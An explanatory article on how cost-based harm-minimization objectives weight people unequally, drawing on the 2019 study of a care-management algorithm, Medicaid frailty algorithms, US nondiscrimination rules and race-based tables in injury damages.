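# Neutral-sounding harm-minimization objectives that value people unequally

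## How can an objective that names no group count people unequally?

A harm-minimization objective is an instruction to make some total of harm as small as possible. Road departments, hospitals and insurers work under such instructions, as does the software that helps them decide where to send a nurse or an inspector. Much of the appeal of these instructions is that they mention nobody in particular. But adding a broken hip and a flooded kitchen into one total requires a common unit. That unit is usually money, because hospitals, courts and insurers already record treatment costs, lost wages, paid claims and repair bills.

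A lawyer who spends six weeks in plaster loses much more pay than a cleaner with the same injury. Someone who wants to minimize total lost pay will therefore protect the lawyer when they can't protect both, even if they have no opinion about lawyers or cleaners.

### Objectives, proxies and labels

An *objective* is the quantity that a person, an organisation or an AI system is told to minimise or maximise. Its *ideal target* is what the objective's author wants it to track, such as injury or the need for medical care. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) use the term in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that want to check their own prediction software. The playbook advises writing down the ideal target before touching any data.

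Databases rarely record need directly, so people use a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing they care about. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) gives cost in place of need as its leading example. The recorded outcome that a statistical model learns to predict is its *label*. *Label choice bias* is error that differs between groups and comes from predicting a proxy instead of the ideal target.

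*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines label bias as a systematic mismatch between the observed label and the thing of interest, where the relationship between the two differs across groups. The difference between groups matters because a proxy that understated everyone's harm by half would measure harm poorly but still be a good guide to whom to protect.

### The implied weight

Write *i* for a person and *a* for an action that a decision maker could take. Let p_i(a) be person *i*'s chance of suffering the harm if the decision maker takes action *a*, and let h_i be the size of that harm. The intended aim is to choose the action that minimizes

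Σ p_i(a) · h_i

summed over everybody affected. But nobody has a column of h_i. What the records hold is m_i, the money that the harm would produce, and so the decision maker minimizes

Σ p_i(a) · m_i

instead. Now define w_i = m_i / h_i, the amount of money recorded per unit of real harm to person *i*. Since m_i equals w_i · h_i, the second sum is the same as

Σ w_i · p_i(a) · h_i

which is the intended objective with each person's harm multiplied by w_i. This multiplier is the *implied weight*. Nobody chose it, and it appears nowhere in the instruction.

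Only the ratios between people's weights affect the choice between actions. Doubling every weight w_i doubles every action's total, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

Suppose two streets each have ten equally serious injuries a year, and the city has one road-safety crew. The crew would cut injuries by 20% on street A or by 30% on street B. The city's records list an injury at $50,000 on A and $30,000 on B.

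| | Street A | Street B |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries a year without the crew | 10 | 10 |
| Injuries the crew would prevent | 2 | 3 |
| Recorded cost of one injury | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Recorded cost the crew would save | $100,000 | $90,000 |

A planner who minimizes recorded cost sends the crew to street A. One more person is injured that year than if the crew had gone to street B, but the recorded cost is $10,000 lower. The planner can make this choice without knowing who lives on either street.

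The crew goes to A whenever two injuries there cost more than three on B, which happens when the recorded cost of an injury on A is more than 1.5 times that on B. Here the ratio is about 1.67, and because the injuries are equal, it is also the ratio of the implied weights. If the records had put an injury on A at $44,000, the saving there would have been $88,000 and the crew would have gone to B. So an objective can weight people unequally for years without this changing any decision, as long as no two options are close enough for the weights to reverse their ranking.

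The absolute size of the weights matters once the planner compares the saving with the cost of acting. If the crew cost $95,000 a year, it would pay for itself on street A but not on street B. A planner who considered each street separately would then reject a crew for street B, where it would do more good.

Economists use the same arithmetic with weights set on purpose. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) compares two policies of equal cost, one moving 1,000 people from level 2 to level 3 of a welfare scale and the other moving 1,500 people from level 8 to level 9. A plain head count favours the larger group. With weights of 100 for the step near the bottom and 50 for the step near the top, the totals are 100,000 and 75,000, so the smaller, worse-off group comes first. The break-even ratio between the weights is again 1.5. Unlike the planner's weights, which came from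 invoices, these are printed in the calculation, where a reader can object to them, and they favour people who have less.

The idea that decisions contain implicit weights is also old. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) describes research in public finance that infers a government's welfare weights from its policies, on the assumption that the government is maximizing a weighted sum of welfare. An early example, from 1977, inverted the standard model of optimal income tax. The formula w_i = m_i / h_i is instead used to predict the choices that the records will produce, and it requires some independent measure of h_i.

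### Why recorded money departs from harm

One reason is unequal access to services. A person who cannot get treatment will have a small medical bill, however badly hurt. Doyle (2005), in *Health Insurance, Treatment and Outcomes*, linked police reports of severe car crashes in Wisconsin to hospital records. The police reports provided a measure of crash severity that did not depend on doctors, who might already have been treating the uninsured differently. Crash victims without health insurance received 20% less treatment than the privately insured, and their death rate was 1.4 percentage points higher, against an average of 3.8%. Because uninsured people might differ from insured people in other ways, Doyle also looked at drivers who had health insurance but no car insurance, a group with similar observable characteristics, and found no such gap. In this case, recorded spending, the proxy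 for harm, falls as the harm rises.

Lost time is valued by earnings, so the same disabling injury is counted as a larger loss when it happens to a better-paid worker. Courts that compute damages from earnings tables therefore award that worker more.

An insurer or a court also records a loss only if somebody claims it and somebody pays. *Do the poor sue more?* matched 51 patients who had filed malpractice claims with patients who had similar injuries but had not filed, and found that poor patients had about a fifth of the odds of filing that other patients had. For uninsured patients it was about a tenth. With so few claimants, the estimates are very imprecise (the interval for poor patients runs from 0.03 to 0.8). *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice* (2024), which uses the closing statements that New York City lawyers must file when they work for a share of the award, reports that the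 poor there make more claims, even for malpractice. Both findings can be true, since poorer people may well suffer more injuries. A count of claims is therefore of little use for estimating the implied weight until it is divided by a count of injuries. People who file claims may also not be paid. According to UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden from Health Insurance Claim Denials* (2025), low-income patients and their doctors contest denied health claims less often than patients with household incomes above $50,000, and they win less often when they do.

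A metre of floodwater causes more recorded damage in an expensive house than in a cheap one, because repair bills rise with the price of property.

An objective that leaves out money can still weight people unequally. If a city measures h_i by counting injuries from hospital admissions, the injuries of people who never go to hospital count as zero. This has the same effect on the people left out as choosing the wrong quantity, but *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* treats it as a separate fault because the label names the right quantity and the errors in recording it vary by group.

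### Why deleting race or income from the inputs does not help

Taking sensitive facts out of the data would change nothing in the street example, because the planner's file never contained anybody's race or income. It contained only two dollar figures, and the disparity is in those figures.

Prediction models behave the same way. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical spending, without using race as an input. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than equally ill White patients, so accurate predictions of cost were bound to be biased as predictions of illness. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* concludes more generally that a model that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever inputs it uses.

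Part of the reason is that other inputs reveal the deleted fact. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) call such inputs "proxies", for example a name on a CV that reveals the applicant's sex. (Above, "proxy" meant something that replaces the target.) They also tested whether the problem is too few records from disadvantaged groups. Using seven standard datasets, they removed some or all members of those groups from the training data, and separately changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones. Removing people did less damage than the literature would suggest, while wrong labels combined with inputs that reveal group membership could do far more.

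Deleting inputs does sometimes help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, used a synthetic version of the health-cost data to train two models that predict future cost. One used all 150 available predictors. The other used only the 128 that describe current health, leaving out demographics and past spending. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more high-need patients, defined as those with at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

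Their explanation concerns any input that, with the other inputs held fixed, rises with the proxy and falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. Leaving out such an input makes the model no worse at predicting the true outcome, and usually better, at least when the prediction depends on that input linearly. Their main illustration comes from policing. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed district. Offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, so this person has probably offended less than the other, yet is more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses addresses to predict arrests will wrongly rate this person as the greater danger.

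So "does not help" is slightly too strong as a general rule, because deleting an input helps to the extent that it stops a model from learning the gap between proxy and target. If the planner's cost model could not distinguish street A from street B, it would price every injury at the average of $40,000 and the crew would go to B. But the model would also miss any real difference in severity between the streets. Checking whether deletion would help requires knowing how the input relates to the true outcome, and usually nobody has recorded that outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call collecting it the most direct remedy. Removing race or income from the inputs does not change the weights if the sum being minimized still includes a dollar figure that differs by race or income.

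### Unequal weights and unequal outcomes

An unequal outcome does not mean that the objective gave people unequal weights. In the street example, if every injury has the same weight, the crew goes to B because it can prevent more injuries there. That leaves seven injuries on B and ten on A. A's residents might reasonably complain about this, but the objective counted their injuries in full.

An objective that weights people unequally can also produce equal outcomes. Suppose that B started with eight injuries a year and everything else stayed the same. The crew would prevent 2.4 injuries on B, valued at $72,000, compared with $100,000 for those it would prevent on A. The planner therefore sends the crew to A, and both streets finish the year with eight injuries, even though the objective counts an injury on B as three-fifths of an injury on A.

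Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, found the same gap between weights and outcomes in a real programme. They model the value of helping a household as its benefit multiplied by a welfare weight that depends on its characteristics. A programme may then favour a group because it gives that group a higher weight, or because the group benefits more, even if its weight is equal or lower. To tell these apart, they estimated who gained most from PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, in consumption, child health and school attendance. Indigenous households were more likely to receive the programme, but they also benefited so much more that the ranking of households was consistent with weighting them 11.7% lower than non-indigenous ones. This weight is inferred from the ranking, and the officials who drew it up may have had something else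 in mind, since an implied weight describes an objective and is not evidence of anyone's motive.

Outcomes can also fail to match the weights because the decision maker has estimated p_i(a) wrongly. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a 1990s project that used patients' deaths to predict which people with pneumonia needed a hospital bed. A learning algorithm trained on those records predicted that asthma lowers the risk of dying, because doctors had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment kept them alive. The doctors wanted to know each patient's risk if everyone received the same care, but the records reflected only the risk under the care each patient had actually received. Even though every death counted equally, patients with asthma would have been given the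 lowest priority for a bed.

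## What happened when medical spending stood in for medical need?

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex illnesses. These programmes provide a team of dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial software to choose the patients. In their 2019 study of one such product, Obermeyer and colleagues quoted an industry estimate that this type of software scores about 200 million people in the United States every year.

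A health system wants to give the places to the patients who will gain most from them. That gain is difficult to estimate because it is the difference between how a patient would do in the programme and how the same patient would do outside it. Health systems therefore assume that the patients who need the most care will also gain the most, and they buy a prediction of need. The manufacturer in this case predicted medical spending as a substitute for need.

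### Who got a place

The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. The study included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All had insurance, about seven in ten through a commercial plan and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and itemised costs, to predict their total medical spending in the year ahead. The manufacturer deliberately excluded race from these inputs.

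The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. If a patient's score was above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their primary care doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the number of active chronic conditions each patient had in the year of the prediction. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Because this count includes only conditions that doctors had diagnosed, the researchers also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results. At any given score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 points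 higher. Based on clinical trials and long-term studies, gaps of that size correspond to mortality differences of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

So a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to qualify. To find out how many places this affected, the researchers simulated removing the gap. They swapped a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the disparity, and a hospital should not expect a better algorithm to reach it.

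### Right about cost, wrong about illness

A score is *calibrated* if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. The algorithm's score was nearly calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients' later costs averaged $5,147 and White patients' averaged $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted with actual spending would have found little error, and it would have looked like a slight underestimate of Black patients' spending.

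The same scores failed the test when the outcome was illness, because yearly spending was $1,801 lower for Black patients than for equally ill White patients. For example, if each condition costs $5,000 a year in a White patient and $4,000 in a Black patient, a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each cost $20,000. A perfect predictor of cost will give them the same score, and the hospital will consider them equally needy.

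In the study, Black and White patients at the 97th percentile had about the same expected cost, but Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A Black patient's condition therefore counted roughly 0.79 times as much as a White patient's in the competition for a place. This calculation treats all chronic conditions as equally bad, which they aren't, but the blood tests also suggest that Black patients were sicker at the same expected cost.

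Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, but their average spending was higher, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. Their average score was also slightly higher (the 52nd percentile, compared with the 50th). But they had 58% more active conditions (1.90 on average, compared with 1.20) and cost only 12% more. Roughly, their extra illness added about $2,700 to average spending and the lower spending at equal illness subtracted $1,801, leaving the $902 difference between the averages. Anyone checking a cost-based objective for unequal weights has to compare people who are equally ill, because a much sicker group can cost more overall and still have each illness counted for less.

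The money also went to different kinds of care. Black patients had more emergency visits (0.35 a year, against 0.19) and fewer outpatient visits (4.31, against 4.94). More of their spending was on dialysis and less on specialists and planned surgery. Holding the specific illnesses constant as well reduced the gap to $1,144, so part of the $1,801 reflects a different mix of diseases.

The patients all had insurance, so lack of insurance, the cause in Doyle's study of car crashes, cannot explain the gap between them. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may find it harder to travel to a clinic or to take time away from work and children. They also point to relations between patients and doctors, citing an experiment in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. The hospital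 data cannot show how much each cause contributes to the gap, and the scores would be the same whichever cause was responsible.

### What changed when the label changed

The researchers then built three models of their own from the hospital's data, using the same method, again without race, and changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers fitted the models on two-thirds of the data and used the rest to see which patients each would put in the top 3%.

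| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The patients chosen for their predicted illness accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those chosen for their predicted cost, so the new model would be worse for a payer that only wanted to find expensive patients. But the two groups accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs, at 18.2% and 18.7% respectively.

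A label measured in dollars need not be as unequal as total spending was. The model for avoidable cost also used a sum of money as its label, yet it raised the Black share by half. This is probably because emergency and hospital care make up a larger share of what hospitals spend on Black patients than on white patients, so an illness that never led to a specialist's bill could still appear in those costs.

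### What the doctors did

Primary care doctors knew their patients and did not have to follow the algorithm's score when enrolling them in the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from among those with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

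Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. This may overstate the correction, since they found no evidence that the difference between 18.3% and 19.2% was more than chance (P = 0.83). The people who enrolled also had no more illness than random choice within scores would have produced. They had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the population, against 3.4% for random choice within scores and 6.4% for choosing by predicted health. Enrolment also depended on programme rules about matters such as nursing-home residence and continuous insurance, but human review did very little here to undo the effect of the label.

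### The 84% correction

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They kept the same sample, inputs and training process, and still excluded race. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

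The new label still included cost, and 7,758 excess conditions remained, but people often simplify the 84% figure. NCQA's *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias* (2021), an account of a talk by Obermeyer published by an American organisation that assesses health-care quality, attributes it to retraining the algorithm to predict health. The figure also comes from a trial on the manufacturer's data and does not measure what happened to patients afterwards. In 2019 the researchers were hoping that the manufacturer would put improvements into a later version. The result is good evidence that developers can remove most of this kind of bias by changing one column of the training data, without using race as an input or any special fairness technique.

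### Was cost a reasonable thing to predict?

The manufacturer's use of cost to stand in for need was common. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar models. Insurance claims record everyone's costs in detail, whereas health has no single agreed measure.

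Using spending as the target can also be defended in principle. Care management is partly meant to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs may offer the largest savings. If a health system's real aim is to reduce spending, then spending is the ideal target and a model that predicts it correctly has no label choice bias, so critics would have to object to the aim itself.

But even someone who accepts the aim of saving money has reason to reject total cost as the label. According to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues review, care management saves money by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, but it increases spending on primary care and help at home. The money it could save is therefore mostly avoidable cost. In the hospital's data, a model that predicted avoidable cost found more of it (21.5%) than a model that predicted total cost (18.7%).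 The avoidable-cost label would have been better for a payer that wanted only to save money, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

Predicting chronic conditions is also flawed, because a patient with six stable conditions may gain less from a nurse's attention than a patient with two that are out of control. The study didn't measure how much the programme helped individual patients, so we can't treat 26.7% as the correct Black share any more than 14.1%. The count also relies on diagnoses, so it may miss illnesses in people who see doctors less often. If it missed more illnesses among Black patients, the true gap in illness was larger than the study found.

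The manufacturer's national data show that the bias was not limited to one hospital, at least among people with commercial insurance. But the label experiments and the results on doctors come only from that hospital. The main comparison also left out everyone who was neither Black nor White.

The bias may go in a different direction for other groups or kinds of spending. *Race-Specific Impact of Telehealth Advance Care Planning on Cost of Dementia* (Reed, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied 401 people with dementia in one Nevada clinic system, all on both Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. After adjusting for age, sex, language, other illnesses and whether the patient had discussed future care with a doctor, it estimated that hospital costs were $14,232 higher for Hispanic patients than for White patients, but no higher for Black patients. An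 objective that minimized hospital spending in this clinic system would have given extra weight to Hispanic patients.

The estimate is shaky because only about 70 of the patients were Hispanic, the 95% interval runs from roughly $3,000 to $25,400, and the researchers calculated costs from length of stay and average daily charges rather than from bills. It also covers only hospital costs, and Obermeyer and colleagues found that some kinds of emergency spending were higher for Black patients too. Reed and colleagues think that delayed access to care is part of the problem. If so, the higher spending on Hispanic patients and the lower spending on Black patients could both come from poor access, which reduces routine care and later leads to expensive emergencies. In that case, knowing that a group has poor access isn't enough to predict whether a cost label will give its members too much or too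 little weight, and someone has to check for each kind of cost.

### Finding frail people in Medicaid claims

Most large-scale prediction algorithms are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many developers have stopped using cost as a label since 2019. More is known about public payers, which publish their rules.

A 2025 federal law requires states to make Medicaid coverage for many adults conditional on work, study or volunteering, typically for 80 hours a month. States must have this in place by January 1, 2027, and must exempt people who are "medically frail". States identify these people by running algorithms on insurance claims. *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* (Basu and Berkowitz, 2026) reports that most states adapted their algorithms from tools for predicting deaths or spending, rather than tools for finding working-age adults who have trouble with daily life.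 The algorithms usually use diagnosis codes instead of spending, but a code, like a bill, exists only if the person has seen a doctor.

Basu and Berkowitz simulated how well the algorithms of 17 states would work, using data on 75,043 Medicaid enrollees from a census survey that asks about difficulty with hearing, seeing, thinking, walking, dressing or living independently. For each person who reported a difficulty, they simulated whether the state's list of diagnoses covered it, and then whether it would appear in the claims. In states that demand a doctor's certificate, the person also had to obtain one.

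On average, the algorithms identified 31.4% of disabled adults as frail. The share was lowest in Florida and Arizona, at 14.3%, and highest in New York, at 45.4%. Differences in state rules explain much of this spread. Florida recognises five families of diagnosis and requires both a doctor's certificate and at least two impairments in daily activities. California, at 43.7%, recognises 13 families and identifies people automatically.

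These rates are simulated, and nobody has yet compared the algorithms' results with the medical condition of real applicants. The survey's definition of disability was also broad enough to cover 55.8% of the enrollees, and some of the people the algorithms missed would not count as frail under a sensible reading of the law.

The racial gaps deserve more caution than the gaps between states. The simulated algorithms identified 39.1% of disabled White adults and 26.2% of disabled Black adults, but Basu and Berkowitz built much of that difference into the simulation. They assumed that a qualifying disability would be visible in the claims of 72% of White people and 58% of Black people, citing the 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues for those figures. The simulation therefore shows what the earlier finding would imply for Medicaid but does not independently confirm it.

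A redesigned algorithm found 45.6% of disabled adults. It used the longer list of diagnoses, a lower threshold for impairment and better sharing of medical records, and it did not require a doctor's certificate. It helped Black and White adults by similar amounts, so the gap between them shrank only from 12.8 to 11.5 percentage points. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, whose records are often split between the Indian Health Service and state systems, the gap with White adults fell from 11.6 to 6.3 points.

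Basu and Berkowitz estimate that the redesign would identify 3.8 million more frail adults and prevent about 253,000 people from losing coverage. Both figures look too high. The 14-point improvement was measured among disabled adults, but they multiply it by the number of all adults in the Medicaid expansion. Counting only the 55.8% who report a disability lowers the totals to about 2.1 million and 141,000. The coverage total also relies on the 2018 rate of coverage loss in Arkansas, which may not hold in other states.

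### What American law now requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to software and other tools used to help make decisions about patients. HHS's original proposal referred to "clinical algorithms", which ranged from flowcharts to complex computer models, and was intended for insurers as well as hospitals.

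The provision, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024), bars hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal money from discriminating through their use of such tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. The American College of Radiology gave May 1, 2025 as the deadline for compliance, and noted that by then the government had taken down several of its online compliance guides.

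The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, and the provision does not mention what a tool predicts. A hospital would probably have had to identify the algorithm in the 2019 study because it used age and sex, even though those inputs had nothing to do with its fault. A model that predicted cost from past claims alone, with no demographic inputs, could have the same fault and fall outside this duty. The general ban would still apply to it.

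The provision does not cover many of the tools used in health care because they do not meet the definition of a patient care decision support tool, according to the National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*. When a tool does meet the definition, the hospital using it must comply whether or not Section 1557 also binds the developer, according to *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a guide from the law firm McDermott.

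The provision on decision tools is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only insofar as they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The official notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the decision-tools provision among those affected.

It is now less certain whether a biased label counts as discrimination when nobody intended it. Lawyers call the harm done by a neutral-looking practice *disparate impact*. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it was ending liability for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the general ban on racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The department will still look at statistical disparities, but only together with other evidence and only to judge whether someone discriminated on purpose. Its stated reason was that the old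 standard went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to make decisions by race to avoid trouble with regulators.

*HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, a summary by LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, describes the change as limited to Title VI. *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* (Rosenbaum, 2026), a health law professor's opinion article about a similar Justice Department rule, calls disparate impact a core feature of Section 1557. On that reading, a hospital could still be liable for using a cost label that disadvantaged Black patients. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so HHS could argue that the narrower meaning now applies to both.

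If HHS is right about that, the algorithm in the 2019 study would be very hard to challenge. It did not use race and predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, and its manufacturer began work on a correction once the researchers reported the problem.

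## Why do courts award less for the death or injury of some people?

Economists who testify in American injury trials have often used race in their calculations, unlike the manufacturer of the care-management software, which left it out. They use tables of life expectancy, working life and pay to estimate what an injured person would have earned, and many of these tables have separate columns for men and women and for Black and White people. Two people with the same injury can then receive different awards because the expert looked them up in different columns.

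Some courts and legislatures have rejected this practice. Their usual remedy is a *blended table*, which does not separate people by race or sex. This removes only part of the inequality, because an adult's award for lost earnings depends mainly on what that adult was earning.

### The lost-earnings calculation

An award for a serious injury usually covers medical care, pain and suffering, and lost earnings. To estimate lost earnings, an economist goes through the future year by year. For each year *t*, let s_t be the chance that the person would have been alive, q_t the chance that they would have been working if alive, and e_t the pay they would have received if working. With a discount rate *r*, the loss is

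Σ s_t · q_t · e_t / (1 + r)^t

summed over all future years. The economist divides by (1 + r)^t because the defendant pays the whole sum now, and the plaintiff can invest it until each year's money falls due. If the victim can still do some work, the economist subtracts what they can still earn. If the victim died, the economist subtracts what they would have spent on themselves, because the award goes to the family.

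*For What It's Worth* (Goodman, 2017), a law review note on race and sex in damages, gives a shorter version of the calculation. It replaces the two probabilities with the *working-life expectancy*, the number of years the person would probably have remained in the workforce. The expert then needs only a starting salary, a rate of pay growth and a discount rate.

Ignoring growth and discounting, someone who would have earned $50,000 a year for 40 years has lost $2.0 million, and someone who would have earned $40,000 a year for 35 years has lost $1.4 million. The second person's pay is 20% lower and their working life is 12.5% shorter. Because the formula multiplies pay by years, the award is 30% lower (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7). If both have the same injury, the formula implicitly gives the second person's harm 0.7 times the weight of the first person's.

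Discounting narrows the gap a little because the five missing years come at the end, when each year counts for less. At a discount rate two percentage points above pay growth, the two awards would be about $1.37 million and $1.00 million, a difference of 27%.

Real tables can produce a wider gap. *California Bars the Calculation of Tort Damages Based on Race* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2019) reports a calculation that the *Washington Post* published in 2016 for a Black woman and a White man, both aged 20, with the same education and the same injury. Under the tables, she would receive $1.24 million for future lost wages, 46% less than his $2.28 million.

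Life expectancy also affects the rest of the award, because it determines how many years of medical care and pain the defendant must pay for. In the 2012 government tables that Goodman reproduces, a Black man of 20 could expect to live another 53.7 years and a White man another 57.5. If each needed $100,000 of care a year, the Black man's award for care would be $380,000 lower before discounting. The 3.8-year gap would affect lost earnings less, because most of those years fall after retirement.

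Most courts let each side bring its own tables, and juries decide how much weight to give them. A few courts require a particular table. North Carolina's, for example, is the same for every race and both sexes. According to Goodman, many lawyers in 2017 still relied on working-life tables that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had produced in 1984 from data collected before 1981, when fewer American women had paid jobs.

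### Why the tables matter most for children

An adult's payslips give experts a salary to start from, and a work history helps them estimate how steadily the person would have worked. A four-year-old has neither, so experts make several projections based on different levels of education, such as high school or a bachelor's degree, and take the pay for each level from a table. Race and sex can affect both the expert's judgment of how far the child would have gone in school and the expert's choice of pay and working life for that level.

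In a 2009 survey by the National Association of Forensic Economists, the professional body for economists who testify in court, 92% of respondents said they would consider sex when projecting an injured child's wages, and 44% said they would consider race. Engstrom and Rabin add that a low projection can keep a case out of court. Injury lawyers in the United States usually work for a share of the award, so they have less reason to accept a client whose award will be small.

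### Two rulings by one judge

James McMillan became quadriplegic when a Staten Island ferry crashed in 2003. The City of New York, which ran the ferry, offered statistics suggesting that Black people with spinal cord injuries die sooner than others with the same injuries. McMillan had claimed damages for medical care and suffering, but not for lost wages. A shorter life expectancy would therefore reduce the number of years of care the city had to fund.

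In *McMillan v. City of New York* (Weinstein, 2008), the federal judge Jack Weinstein refused to use race-based life expectancy figures. He argued that racial categories are crude and that much of the gap in life expectancy between Black and White Americans is linked to income and where people live. He cited a study of 23 local areas that found Black residents of the better-off parts of New York City lived about as long as White people nationally. Weinstein also noted that McMillan's damages would buy him better care than the average American with quadriplegia receives, so past averages were a poor guide to how long he would live.

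Weinstein also gave constitutional reasons. A court that relies on a racial table classifies people by race, which equal protection permits only for very strong reasons. He also treated compensation for an injury as a kind of property, so a court that reduces it arbitrarily denies due process.

Weinstein's argument about income could also support tables split by income, which he would probably have liked no better than tables split by race. If income explains most of the racial gap in life expectancy, such tables would be more accurate, but they would give poor people of every race fewer years of care. The constitutional argument avoids this problem but covers only race. Weinstein went on to use life expectancy figures for men in general, and for men with quadriplegia in particular, so his calculation still took sex into account.

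Seven years later he applied the same rule to earnings. *G.M.M. v. Kimpson* (Weinstein, 2015) concerned a boy under four whose family had rented a Brooklyn apartment containing lead paint. His father had a bachelor's degree and his mother a master's. An expert for the family found that, of 14 relatives, all had finished high school and 60% had a bachelor's degree. The landlord's economist relied on national figures for Hispanic men, of whom 13.1% had a bachelor's degree or higher. According to The Cullman Times' *In lawsuits, race and gender can diminish awards*, the family's lawyers asked for $3.4 million and the landlord's side proposed $1.5 million.

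Weinstein interrupted the landlord's lawyer during questions about how few Hispanic men have master's degrees. He told the jury that it could consider this boy's family and home but not the average for Hispanic people. The landlord's economist then had to recalculate, and he estimated the loss at $2,509,542 if the boy would have earned a bachelor's degree and $1,384,776 if the boy would only have finished high school. The jury awarded $2,005,000 in total.

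The ruling helped this boy because his parents were graduates. A child in the next apartment with the same amount of lead in his blood, but whose parents had left school at 18, could have ended up with the lower figure, which is 55% of the higher one. That is almost the same ratio as between the Black woman and the White man in the *Washington Post*'s calculation. Weinstein noted that lead poisoning mostly affects children from poor families in old housing. These children's family backgrounds are the least likely to support a high projection.

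Neither ruling was much contested. New York City could have defended racial tables in writing but did not, and neither side in the lead-paint case objected when Weinstein excluded ethnicity. He was a trial judge, so his decisions do not bind other courts. In 2015 he acknowledged that he had still not decided whether tables split by sex were lawful. He quoted the law professor Anthony Sebok, who had asked after the first ruling why the same principle would not apply to sex-based tables.

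Other judges have avoided the constitutional question. In a 1991 case in federal court in Washington, D.C., the government proposed using projections for Black men to value the lost earnings of someone with a White mother and a Black father. The court used the average earnings of all persons instead. In *United States v. Bedonie* (2004), a judge in Utah was deciding what two convicted defendants owed for killing a 22-year-old Native American man and a three-month-old Native American girl. He ordered the economist to redo the calculation without considering race or sex, out of fairness to victims of violent crime, and an appeals court later upheld that choice.

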